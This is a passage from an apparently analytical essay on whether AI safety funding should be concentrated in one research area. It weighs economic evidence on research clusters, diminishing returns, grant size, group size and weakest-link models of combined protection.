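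The causal claim depends on whether these clusters would have developed similarly without the war. Before 1940, their patenting followed parallel trends. Gross and Sampat also argue that OSRD chose projects for their immediate military use, with little thought for their commercial future. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where OSRD based its radar research, patenting in computers and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to its earlier level. By 1965 it was more than ten times as high as before the war.

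Temporary funding thus had effects that kept growing for decades after it ended. Gross and Sampat tested several explanations. The growth did not come from patents that cited OSRD inventions, and it came mainly from firms that had not been OSRD contractors. It was similar in clusters that received a lot of government research money after the war and those that received little. They concluded that the remaining explanation was increasing returns, as firms and inventors attracted others and learned from them. Several other findings fit this, including the arrival of new firms and a rise in citations between patents in the same cluster. But they did not measure how a researcher's output changes with the size of a cluster, so the case for increasing returns depends largely on ruling out alternatives.

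Two of their results limit what a funder can conclude. First, the effect came entirely from counties that were already among the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s. If that carries over to AI safety, a sudden increase in funding would do more for an area that already has capable people than for one that is nearly empty, which weakens the case for trying to rescue a very neglected area with thirty recruits. Second, clusters with little OSRD funding declined after the war, so some of the growth elsewhere may have been research that moved. A funder who wants more safety work in total gains nothing when an area grows only by taking researchers from another.

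Relocation between counties cannot explain all of the growth in patenting, though. In the technologies that OSRD funded most heavily, American patenting after the war grew over 50% more than patenting in Britain and France. That comparison is relative to technologies that OSRD did not fund, so part of the gain may still have come from work shifting away from them. In a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalising too freely from the wartime effort.

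### Software for AI safety and who pays for it

AI safety has its own shared tools. In interpretability, researchers use open-source libraries such as TransformerLens to record and alter the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Without such a library, each new team would have to write this code before its first experiment. Evaluation frameworks provide similar shared code for testing what a model can do. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets a researcher combine a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a method of scoring the answers. Download counts would show how many people use these tools, but not how much research time they save. The tools also need upkeep, since a library written for one model design may not work on the next.

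Private companies have a reason to underfund groundwork of this kind. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI safety research combines high upfront costs with large spillovers. A company that develops a new safety method pays the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the method and get much of the benefit. This problem is worse for exploratory research than for small improvements to established methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers. Trout leaves open how much exploratory research AI safety will require, but he sees plenty of room for it because the field is so young. He dates the start of serious work on understanding the circuits inside neural networks to 2020, and the science of testing for dangerous capabilities to a paper from 2024.

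Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single mutual insurer owned jointly by the AI companies. The insurer would benefit from fewer catastrophes, so it would have a reason to fund safety research. Because it would cover the whole industry, competitors could no longer benefit from that research without helping to pay for it. He compares this with American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plant operators set up a joint institute that inspects plants, conducts research and collects best practices, and they must belong to it to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer.

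Trout infers the spillovers from economic research on intangible assets in general and does not measure them for AI safety. He also works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. Still, his reasoning is plausible, and it supports the premise that companies will not supply everything that is missing. It supports putting most effort into one research area less well. Trout expects his insurer to back work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability, so one organisation would be paying for research that is still spread over several areas. He also admits that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to their customers' existing products, although the unpaid setup costs are probably highest there.

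### Tools that every area can use

Shared tools may even count against concentration. If a tool works in every area, building it for one area reduces the effort needed to set up the others. Suppose two areas each take 10 units of effort to set up, 8 of which go on software that both could use, and each further unit of effort yields one unit of progress. With 40 units of effort, working in one area yields 30 units of progress. Working in both yields 20 if each area has its own software, but 28 if they share it, because the second area then takes only 2 units to set up.

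With a shared tool, concentration is still 2 units ahead, but a much weaker reason for spreading, such as mildly diminishing returns or a modest risk on the neglected route, is enough to make spreading the better choice. Sharing also weakens the argument from momentum. If researchers in both areas add to one common stock of results and draw on it equally, past results make everyone more productive and give no reason to prefer one area over the other.

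How much the objection matters depends on how general the tools are. Evaluation software supports it, because a biologist testing whether a model can help design a virus and an alignment researcher testing whether it deceives its users can use the same framework, though each has to write different tasks and scoring rules. Interpretability tools are less general. They may help with audits for hidden goals and planted loyalties, but not with screening orders for synthetic DNA.

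The wartime data suggest a similar limit. Gross and Sampat found that OSRD funding in one technology area also raised patenting in other areas in the same county, but the effect was weaker for less similar technologies. Methods that seem easy to transfer can also be hard to reuse in animal advocacy. When a reader suggested reusing corporate campaigns for neglected causes, Šimčikas replied that such campaigns need well-known companies whose customers care about animals, and he doubted that the baitfish trade had any. He thought that advocates' experience of lobbying legislators would transfer better.

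The objection is therefore strongest for routes that researchers can study by running tests on models. It is much weaker for a seizure of power, where much of the work concerns laws, military command and the internal rules of AI companies. Someone who starts on those problems will have to do most of the setup work again, however good the software for testing models has become.

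## Clusters of researchers

Newcomers to a research area need some knowledge that people rarely write down. For example, a researcher who wants to test a model for hidden goals can download the code, but she also has to know which surprising results usually turn out to be bugs. She would learn that faster from someone at the next desk who has already made the mistakes.

In economics, a *cluster* is a group of nearby people or firms in the same line of work. People in a cluster can pass on know-how and get criticism quickly. A colleague may spot a flaw in an experiment before it runs, while a journal referee might find it a year later. Mentoring is also easier, but it takes up the mentor's time, so a cluster can absorb newcomers only as fast as its members can train them.

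A cluster also helps researchers find jobs that suit them. Suppose the fit between a researcher and a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she takes the best of n jobs. The expected fit is n/(n + 1), which is 0.50 with one job, 0.91 with ten and 0.95 with twenty. So extra employers improve matching a lot at first, but add little once a cluster has ten suitable ones.

People can cluster by place, by organisation or by topic, and arguments for concentration often don't distinguish between the three. People who work on AI safety in London form a cluster by place, whoever employs them and whatever they study. The staff of an AI company form a cluster by organisation, even if they work in several cities. People who work on interpretability form a cluster by topic, even if they never meet. Only clustering by topic means putting most effort into one research area. Job matching depends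 mainly on place, since most people don't want to move for each new job. Critics have to understand the work, so good criticism depends more on topic.

### Inventors in American cities

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti 2021) gives the best-known recent estimate of how clusters affect researchers' output. It uses data on 109,846 American inventors from 1971 to 2007. A cluster is one research field in one city, and the paper covers five broad fields, such as computer science, in 179 cities, for a total of 895 clusters. The size of an inventor's cluster is the number of other inventors in it, as a share of all inventors in the field that year. An inventor's output is the number of patents they file in a year, with credit for joint patents split equally among co-inventors.

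Large clusters may attract better inventors, so Moretti looked at how the same inventor's output varied with the size of her cluster, controlling for her employer and for anything that affected her whole city in a given year. He found that a 10% larger cluster went with about 0.67% more patents per inventor, an elasticity of 0.0676. The estimate in his 2019 working paper was 0.0662.

Output per person is proportional to S^0.0676, where S is the size of the cluster. Doubling the cluster raises each person's output by 4.8%, since 2^0.0676 is 1.048 (the increase is 4.7% with the earlier version's exponent of 0.066). Total output is the number of people times output per person, so it grows with S^1.0676, or S^1.066 in the earlier version. The exponent is above 1, so returns are increasing, but weakly. The derivative of S^1.0676 is 1.0676·S^0.0676, so a newcomer adds her own output, S^0.0676,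 and raises the combined output of everyone else in the cluster by an amount equal to 6.8% of her own.

At this elasticity, even huge differences in cluster size have moderate effects on an inventor's output. In 2007 the San Francisco Bay Area had 867 times as many computer science inventors as Gainesville, Florida, the median cluster. The formula predicts that an inventor would produce 58% more in the Bay Area than in Gainesville. Dividing a budget equally between two clusters, rather than funding one, would lose under 5% of total output with an exponent of 1.0676, compared with 29% with the exponent of 1.5 in the earlier example.

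Moretti also calculated how American patenting would change if each field's inventors were spread equally across cities. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would produce 23% less each, and those in Memphis would produce 23% more. Many more inventors live in the large clusters, so the country's yearly total would fall by 11.2% (11.07% in the earlier version). If cities moved only halfway towards equal sizes, the total would fall by 2.5%. A loss of 11% is not very large for a change as drastic as scattering every field across 179 cities.

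All these figures use the elasticity for the top 10% of inventors by lifetime patents. Moretti focused on them because they appear in the data for longer. The elasticity is very different for other groups:

| Inventors included | Elasticity | Extra output per person from doubling the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 1.3% |
| Top 25% | 0.037 | 2.6% |
| Top 10% | 0.067 | 4.7% |
| Top 5% | 0.102 | 7.3% |
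| Top 1% | 0.250 | 18.9% |

The effect across all inventors is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The national estimate of 11% applies the figure for the top 10% of inventors to all inventors, so it may well be too high. But a funder who can attract a field's very best people to one city might gain more than the main estimate suggests.

### Does the size of a cluster cause the extra patents?

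A correlation between cluster size and output does not show that moving people together makes them more productive. Moretti's most intuitive evidence for this effect comes from Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed about half of all inventors in 1996. As digital cameras replaced film, Kodak cut its research, and the number of its inventors in the city fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. Rochester's cluster shrank by about half relative to other cities.

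Moretti studied Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography. When he followed the same inventors over time, their output fell by about 20% between 1996 and 2007 relative to inventors elsewhere. Comparing everyone present in 1996 with everyone present in 2007 gave a fall of only 6% to 9%. Those smaller falls still imply an elasticity of 0.13 to 0.23, roughly two to three and a half times the main estimate. However, Rochester is a single city, and anything else that went wrong there after 1996 could have had the same effect. Xerox, another large employer, was also in trouble, although leaving out its inventors made little difference to the smaller estimate.

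To test the relationship across all cities, Moretti checked whether inventors' output began to rise before they moved to a large cluster, as it should if employers there hire inventors whose careers are already taking off. He found no such rise. He also had to account for local factors that affect both cluster size and output. For instance, a city's biotech subsidies may attract more biologists and also pay for better equipment for each of them.

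Moretti's solution was to use an *instrumental variable*, a source of change in cluster size that should have no other connection with an inventor's output. He used the growth, in other cities, of firms that also had inventors in the local cluster. For example, Microsoft had three computer science inventors in Boston in 1996. If it was expanding across the rest of the country, it would probably expand in Boston too, for reasons that had nothing to do with Boston. Using only this kind of change, Moretti found an elasticity of about 0.05, which seemed to confirm that larger clusters raise output.

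Neither check has held up. In a comment on Moretti's paper, Wiebe (2026) showed that the timing analysis did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving, and he found no effect when he corrected this. Moretti's code for the instrumental variable did not sort the data by city, so it calculated changes between different cities instead of changes over time within one. With that error fixed, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

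Clusters may still have an effect despite these results. Wiebe notes that the data may record some moves wrongly, which would hide a real effect. The original correlation of 0.0676 also remains, as does the Rochester comparison, which his main corrections do not address. But the two checks were the main reason to think the correlation across cities was causal, so 1.0676 is now better treated as an illustration than as a measured fact about research.

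Wiebe describes eight smaller problems in *Moretti replication published in AER*, two of which matter for increasing returns. Moretti had reported that inventors in larger clusters also produce better patents, measured by later citations. His code added 0.00001 to every citation count so that it could take the logarithm for patents with no citations. This gives enormous weight to the difference between no citations and one. When Wiebe added 1 instead, the effect changed sign, and patents from larger clusters appeared worse. One possible reason is that large firms in large clusters file many patents mainly for use in lawsuits.

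Another correction had the opposite effect. Moretti had found that the elasticity was about the same in small and large clusters. After Wiebe fixed an error in that test, it was much higher in large ones, and the estimated loss from equalising clusters was about three times as large. When he also allowed for the lower quality of patents, the estimated loss fell back to roughly Moretti's original figure. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's paper because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its housing policy grants. Wiebe advises readers not to change their minds much because of Moretti's paper.

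### When colleagues die or lose their jobs

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measures the value of colleagues by tracking the co-authors of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the co-authors published 5% to 8% less on average, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. Since nobody chose the timing of the deaths, the decline is unlikely to have had some other cause.

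The losses from a star's death depended strongly on subject, and people who worked on similar problems suffered them wherever they were. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that spillovers stay within a field of ideas, and that physical and social distance matter less. This suggests that much of what researchers give each other is ideas, which are easy to send by letter or email to those who can use them.

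Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, reached a compatible conclusion by studying a much larger loss of scientists. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody. Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, and found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department reduced their output, even when those colleagues were outstanding.

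Moretti lists both studies among those that did not find positive spillovers. That is misleading for *Superstar Extinction*, which found spillovers between researchers who shared a subject, though not between those who shared only a location. Both studies may also be compatible with a local effect among inventors. Academics publish their results, so a chemist in Munich could read about work in Berlin. Firms keep much of their know-how secret, and an inventor may learn of it only from a friend at another company or by hiring someone who worked there. Two physicists in one department may also work on such different problems that neither can help the other much.

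*Superstar Extinction* is the better evidence for concentrating on one topic, because it shows that people gain from others who work on the same thing. However, it measures the effect of losing an exceptional collaborator, not the effect of a field's size. Suppose a star has 50 collaborators who would each produce 5% to 8% less without her. Their combined loss would equal the output of 2.5 to 4 people, far more than the 6.8% of one person's output that Moretti's estimate gives for an ordinary newcomer. If the field grew from 50 people to 200, she could not work closely with all of them, and the average benefit per person might fall. A small research area may therefore do better by recruiting two or three outstanding people than by trying to become large.

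### Gathering AI safety researchers in one place

AI safety already has two large geographic clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and several independent safety organisations work across the bay in Berkeley. London has Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI bring smaller groups together.

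Training programmes have grown up around these offices. MATS, which pairs people new to safety research with experienced mentors, ran cohorts in both Berkeley and London in 2025. ARENA, a course in London, teaches the programming skills needed for safety research. Both depend on having many specialists nearby who can teach, and employers who may hire the participants afterwards.

The Berkeley and London clusters each cover several research areas. MATS, in Berkeley, has mentors in interpretability, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities and AI governance, among other subjects. The AI Security Institute, in London, studies misuse, such as help with biological weapons, as well as ways to keep control of misaligned systems. A MATS participant who comes to Berkeley for interpretability can later take a job in evaluation without moving.

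Moretti's measure of cluster size would be the same for 200 computer scientists in one city whether they all worked on interpretability or were split evenly among four areas of computer science. His fields are so broad that most technical AI safety would fit inside a single one. So even if his elasticity is right, it supports gathering safety researchers in a few cities more than it supports concentrating them on one topic.

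Neighbours help only if their work is similar enough. Moretti found that inventors did not gain, on average, from large local clusters in the other four fields, though semiconductor inventors seemed to gain from being near computer scientists. This suggests that researchers who test models for deception may gain from living near those who test them for dangerous biological knowledge, because both groups use similar methods. Someone who studies how soldiers could refuse to take part in an AI-assisted coup would probably learn more from military lawyers in Washington.

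None of these studies measured the access that organisations provide. Researchers inside an AI company can study systems before release, ask the people who trained them what went wrong, and use the company's computers. An independent researcher in the same city has none of this access, even if she has many friends at the company. For work that needs it, joining the right organisation probably matters more than living in the right place. But this doesn't determine which topic to work on, because a company that trains advanced models can employ specialists in misuse and security as well as alignment.

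The size of the effect also matters to a funder deciding whether to pay researchers to move. Suppose the Bay Area had twice as many safety researchers as London. Moretti's elasticity implies that moving one researcher from London to the Bay Area would raise the combined output of the two clusters by about 5% of what one London researcher produces. If rent and salaries were 20% higher in the Bay Area, the funder would do better to leave her in London. The case for moving is much stronger for someone who works alone in a city with no other safety researchers, especially if she is still learning and has nobody to check whether a surprising result is due to a bug.

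## Crowding, duplication and narrowing

A researcher working alone gains a lot from her first few colleagues. Her three-hundredth colleague probably helps her much less, and may already be working on the problem she was about to start. If returns diminish from the first few researchers onward, the first premise of the argument for concentration fails. If they start to diminish only later, the second premise fails for any area that has grown past that point.

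### Why an extra researcher might add less

People tend to solve the easy problems first. If a team could learn something important about a small model in a week, somebody has probably done it already, and the remaining questions may take a year each. This kind of depletion depends on the total work done in the area, not on how many people work there now. A team of ten would reach the same hard problems as a team of a hundred, but later.

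Duplication depends on how many people work at the same time. Suppose an area has 100 equally promising problems, and each team picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. On average, ten teams would cover 9.6 different problems, 100 teams would cover 63, and 200 would cover 87. After 100 teams have chosen, the next one has a 37% chance of picking a problem no other team has chosen. Teams that shared their plans could avoid most of this duplication. Funders also try to prevent overlap, but *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) notes that grant reviewers often lack data on what the funder already supports. Some duplication is useful because a second team may catch the first one's mistakes.

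Later recruits may also be less suited to the work. Suppose 200 people might join an area, their suitability is spread evenly from 1 to 0, and the best join first. The first 50 average 0.875 and the last 50 average 0.125. But a young area often can't recruit in that order, because many of the best candidates will join only once it has secure jobs and a good reputation. The quality of recruits may therefore rise before it falls.

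Researchers in a large area can't read everything, so they read what everyone else cites. A new approach to alignment could be better than the established ones and still go unnoticed. The area would then explore fewer ideas than its size suggests.

### Logarithmic returns

The mathematical case for diminishing returns relies mainly on depletion. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt considered an area with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. He assumed that hard problems are worth about as much as easy ones, and that no problem is worth far more than the rest. In the table, all problems are worth the same and researchers start with the easiest.

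| Effort per problem | Number of problems | Total effort so far | Total solved | Solved per unit of effort at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,110 | 30 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11,110 | 40 | 0.001 |

Each stage takes ten times as much effort as the one before and solves another ten problems. Progress therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort x, and the value of the next unit of effort is proportional to 1/x.

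Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that they know nothing about difficulty and work on all the problems at once. He used 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. With 1,000 units of effort they solved 58 problems, and with 2,000 they solved 81. Over that range the value of the next unit fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 on a logarithmic curve. With 200 such problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. So the logarithmic law can be roughly right even if researchers choose their problems badly.

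For concentration, the law's most important assumption is that the problems are separate. Suppose that finishing each stage in the table made all the remaining problems ten times easier. Every stage would then take 10 units, and returns would be constant. If it made them more than ten times easier, returns would increase. The law therefore describes areas where results help little with later problems, and people who favour concentration usually deny that their area is like that.

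Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. It grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Under a square-root curve, ten times the effort cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. That is a gentler decline, but still a decline from the start. (Cotton-Barratt doubts that first-rate contributors are a good measure of progress.)

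Funders also use different curves. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But for its funding of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Open Philanthropy used a curve where the value of the next dollar is proportional to x^(−0.375), with x being the amount of funding. On that curve, the next dollar does only 2.4 times as much good in an area with a tenth of the funding, other things being equal.

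Cotton-Barratt argues that expected returns are often logarithmic even for a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose that only a mature alignment method reduces the risk, and that developing one could take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. The first 1,000 researcher-years would give a one-in-three chance of success, and another 9,000 would raise it to two in three. Expected returns would diminish after the first 100 researcher-years, even though the method would reduce no risk until it was mature. To expect S-shaped returns with a long rising part, we would need a more definite idea of how hard the problem is.

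### Neglect as a guide to impact

Even if returns are logarithmic, a neglected area may not be a better place to give. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that other donors usually have reasons for their choices. Suppose the next dollar is worth 10/x in area A and 1/x in area B, where x is the area's current funding. Well-informed donors with the same values would divide $110 so that A got $100 and B got $10. The next dollar would then be worth 0.10 in either area, so B would be no better a place to give, despite having a tenth of A's funding.

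Real donors are less well informed and disagree about values, so neglect is still some evidence that a cause deserves more funding. But the contributor recommended looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, such as caring less about those who would benefit. This seems right for AI safety. If companies underfund a line of research because competitors would share the benefits, that is a better reason to fund it than a low headcount alone.

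Another contributor replied that diminishing returns are the normal case. Besides Cotton-Barratt's argument and the evidence on research productivity, the contributor cited studies of lobbying and election spending, and argued that funders run out of their best options as they spend more. They also argued that very effective work can't stay that effective at every scale, because the probability of extinction can't fall below zero. But they accepted that growing a movement has compounding returns, because new members recruit others.

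The original contributor answered that the lobbying study compared issues with more and less public attention, so it does not show what a second dollar does for the same issue. Another participant noted that a campaign for a new law achieves little until it has persuaded a majority of legislators. Work on AI legislation could have increasing returns for the same reason.

The limit on how far risk can fall is a good reason to think returns must diminish eventually, but an area with 50 researchers may be nowhere near that limit. EA Forum's *Diminishing returns* also records a dissenting view from Michael Dickens, who argued in 2016 that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) had no detectable diminishing returns. Far fewer people worked on AI safety then, so his claim could have been true at the time but no longer hold for the field today.

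### Larger grants

Researchers have much more data on the size of grants than on the size of research areas. Aagaard and colleagues screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 in detail. Nineteen of the 92 compared grant size with measures such as publications and citations. In 17 of those 19, larger grants were associated with worse results, made no discernible difference, or had stagnant or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found benefits but did not check whether they diminished as grants grew.

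The thresholds for diminishing returns varied widely. At one American medical research institute, funding above about $250,000–300,000 per laboratory was associated with only modest gains, and output fell above about $750,000. At another, returns to basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million per grant. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large, but that most countries and fields need less concentrated funding than they now have.

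One of the larger studies in the review covers every university researcher in Québec outside the arts and humanities. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 researchers from 1998 to 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. They fitted the curve Q = αK^β, where K is a researcher's yearly funding, Q is yearly output or citation impact, and α and β are constants. Returns diminish if β is below 1. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.079, for highly cited papers in the social sciences, to 0.321, for all papers in the natural sciences and engineering. At β = 0.321, doubling a researcher's funding is associated with 25% more papers.

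These estimates depend heavily on a few unusual researchers. When Mongeon and colleagues left out the outliers, β rose to 0.924 for papers in the natural sciences and engineering. For highly cited papers in the same fields it reached 1.220, which means increasing returns. The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in these fields, who received 40 times as much funding as the others on average and published five times as many papers. Many were deans or heads of department, so they may have had little time for research. Others may have been coordinating large projects or supervising junior staff. The study can't separate these explanations.

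A funder can decide how large to make each grant separately from how much to give each field. It could follow Mongeon and colleagues' advice to give smaller grants to more people and still put every grant into alignment. Aagaard and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of funding by discipline and papers mainly about spillovers or the benefits of clustering. Their review is therefore good evidence against giving a few star researchers most of the money, but it provides little evidence about how to divide effort between research areas.

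### Research groups

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, studied the number of researchers in one subject at one university, which is closer to the size of an area. They assumed that each person produces some output alone and more through each working relationship. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its total output grows faster than its headcount. But a person can work closely with only a limited number of others, so above some breakpoint the group splits into subgroups and output per person grows much more slowly or levels off.

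Suppose output per person in a group of N people is 10 + 2N up to a breakpoint of 25 people, and stays at 60 in larger groups. Five groups of five would produce 500 in total, while one group of 25 would produce 1,500. A group of 50 would produce 3,000, the same as two groups of 25. Adding a person to a group below the breakpoint raises its total by about 10 + 4N, compared with 60 for a group above it. A new recruit therefore adds more to the smaller group only if it has more than 12.5 people, half the breakpoint. Kenna and Berche call this threshold the critical mass.

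The model was tested on the UK's 2008 assessment of university research, in which expert panels graded each group's work. The breakpoint in group size was about 13 people in applied mathematics, 25 in physics and 41 in medical sciences. Pure mathematics showed none, perhaps because even its smallest group, of four people, was already past it. For computer science, the subject closest to technical AI safety, breakpoints of 11, 33 and 49 fitted the data about equally well. In most subjects, output per person was roughly flat above the breakpoint, so each further recruit added about as much as the last.

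Good groups may also grow because they attract people and money. Kenna and Berche reject this as the main explanation because quality would then keep rising with size, without a breakpoint. Their argument is not conclusive, since a university may stop expanding a successful department for lack of money or office space. In the later *Academic research groups* (2015), Berche, Holovatch and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the difficulty of coordinating many people. They also stress that good research is possible below the critical mass.

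### Whole fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that across technologies, industries and firms, research effort had risen substantially while researchers' productivity had fallen sharply. The number of researchers needed to double the transistors on a chip, for example, had risen 18-fold. The paper measures productivity as percentage growth per researcher, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether that is the right benchmark.

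The choice matters a lot for the argument from momentum. In the equation dA/dt = L·A^φ, a steady percentage growth rate requires the number of researchers L to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ). If A is the number of transistors on a chip, it has grown about a millionfold while L has grown 18-fold, which gives a φ of about 0.79. So past progress could greatly help each new researcher even while each doubling of A takes more researchers. Bloom and colleagues' result is strong evidence that percentage growth gets harder to sustain, but not that past results have stopped helping.

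Following a field over time cannot separate the effect of its size from the effect of its age, because the field gets older as it grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined size more directly, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, and that when many new ideas arrive together, none can build up attention. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

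They also measured how *disruptive* each paper was. A paper scores highly if later work cites it without also citing the papers it built on. The first two columns of the table give their estimates, and the third is the product of the first two.

| Papers in the field per year | Share of papers in the top 5% for disruption | Number of such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
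| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields still produce more papers in total that are highly disruptive. The first tenfold increase in size adds 272 and the next adds 240, which is close to what logarithmic returns would predict. The estimates are uncertain, though, and the disruption measure may fall in large fields just because authors there cite famous papers out of habit. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but they could not rule out other causes. For example, their supplementary information covers the possibility that a field first explores many ideas and then grows because it has settled on a fruitful one.

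### Small groups and large fields

The studies measure size in different ways and cover very different ranges.

| Source | What varies in size | Range | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenna and Berche | People in one subject at one university | From 1 to about 80 in applied mathematics | Increasing up to a breakpoint, then usually about constant |
| Aagaard and colleagues | Mostly money per grant | Thresholds from about $250,000 to $4.5 million | Mostly stagnant or diminishing |
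| Mongeon and colleagues | Yearly grant money per researcher | From nothing to well over C$300,000 | Mostly diminishing |
| Bloom and colleagues | Research effort over time | An 18-fold rise for computer chips | Diminishing in percentage terms |
| Chu and Evans | Papers in a field per year | 1,000 to 100,000 | Diminishing |

Returns can increase in small groups and diminish in large fields. A tenth colleague can still read a researcher's drafts and spot her errors, while a ten-thousandth paper competes for readers who already have too much to read. None of these studies provides much evidence about an area of one or two hundred researchers spread over a dozen organisations. Moretti's estimate for inventors suggests weakly increasing returns at larger scales, but it concerns cities and may not be causal.

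Increasing returns within groups give funders a reason to build groups of a reasonable size, but those groups need not all work in the same area. With a breakpoint of 25, a community of 200 could form eight full groups. If groups learned little from one another, they would be as productive on eight subjects as on one, and depletion and duplication would favour spreading them out. Increasing returns would justify putting all eight into alignment only if the eighth group gained more from the other seven than it lost by arriving after them.

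## When progress on one route can make up for neglect of another

If the eighth group gains enough from the other seven, eight groups in alignment produce more than eight groups spread over several routes. But a breakthrough in alignment may do nothing to stop a terrorist from designing a virus. The third premise of the argument for concentration is that progress on one route counts even if people neglect the others. Whether that is true depends on how protection on separate routes combines into overall safety.

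Suppose a funder has B units of effort to divide among n identical areas, one for each route. Area i gets xᵢ units and gives its route a level of protection sᵢ = R(xᵢ), where R is the returns function. Extra effort never lowers protection. Overall safety is S.

### The weakest link

The comparison with a dyke goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the weakest-link model in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, a circular island prone to flooding. In the version in *flooding and weak link game* (2012), each of four inhabitants decides how much effort to put into the dyke on their own land, and one low dyke lets the whole island flood.

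Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to show how this differs from other ways of combining effort. If the wall's strength depends on its builders' total work, their efforts add up. If attackers come over the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, only the largest effort counts, a case known as *best shot*. Hirshleifer and Varian studied what happens when each person chooses his own effort. A funder who divides a budget makes every choice herself, but efforts can still combine in any of these ways.

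In the weakest-link case, S = min(s₁, …, sₙ), and an even split is best whatever the shape of R. An even split gives every area B/n, so S = R(B/n). Any other split gives at least one area less than B/n, so that area's protection, and therefore overall safety, is no higher than R(B/n).

Increasing returns don't change this, however steep they are. If two areas each have R(x) = x² and share a budget of 12, putting everything into one area produces 144 units of protection in total, while an even split produces only 72. But the minimum across the two areas is 36 with the even split and 0 with concentration. Steeper returns also make the same imbalance reduce the minimum by a larger percentage. Moving from 6 and 6 to 7 and 5 lowers it by 17% if R(x) = x, and by 31% if R(x) = x².

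The model gives no advice to a funder who can't afford every setup cost. Suppose each of four areas needs 3 units before it produces anything. With 11 units, at least one area stays below 3 whatever the funder does, so the minimum is zero for every possible division. Guarding three routes out of four then counts for no more than guarding none. That is hard to believe about AI, and it is a good reason to doubt the strict version of the model. (A funder who can build up the areas one after another has more options, but that is a question of timing.)

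An even split is also best only because the areas are identical. If a unit of effort produces 1 unit of protection on one route and a third of a unit on the other, the best way to divide 12 units of effort is to put 3 into the first route and 9 into the second, which gives each route 3 units of protection.

In many cases, extra protection on the stronger routes still helps. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) uses a *weaker link* model of prevention in two regions, in which effort above the lowest level helps less and less the further it exceeds that level.

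### Partial substitution

Economists usually describe the cases between a strict weakest link and perfect replacement with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant:

S = [(s₁^ρ + … + sₙ^ρ)/n]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) uses a version of this formula that approaches Hirshleifer's weakest link at one extreme and his best shot at the other. As σ falls towards 0, S approaches the minimum. As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and S approaches the plain average, so equal gains on any two routes raise S equally. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is the nth root of s₁·s₂·…·sₙ.

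Suppose route 1 has 16 times as much protection as route 2. One more unit of protection on route 2 is then worth 16^(1/σ) times as much as one more on route 1. That is 256 times as much if σ is 0.5, 16 times if σ is 1, and twice as much if σ is 4.

Now give each area the returns function x^α, and take ρ above 0. If all B units go into one area, its protection is B^α and the others have none, so

S = [B^(αρ)/n]^(1/ρ) = B^α · n^(−1/ρ).

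With an even split, every area has protection (B/n)^α, so

S = B^α · n^(−α).

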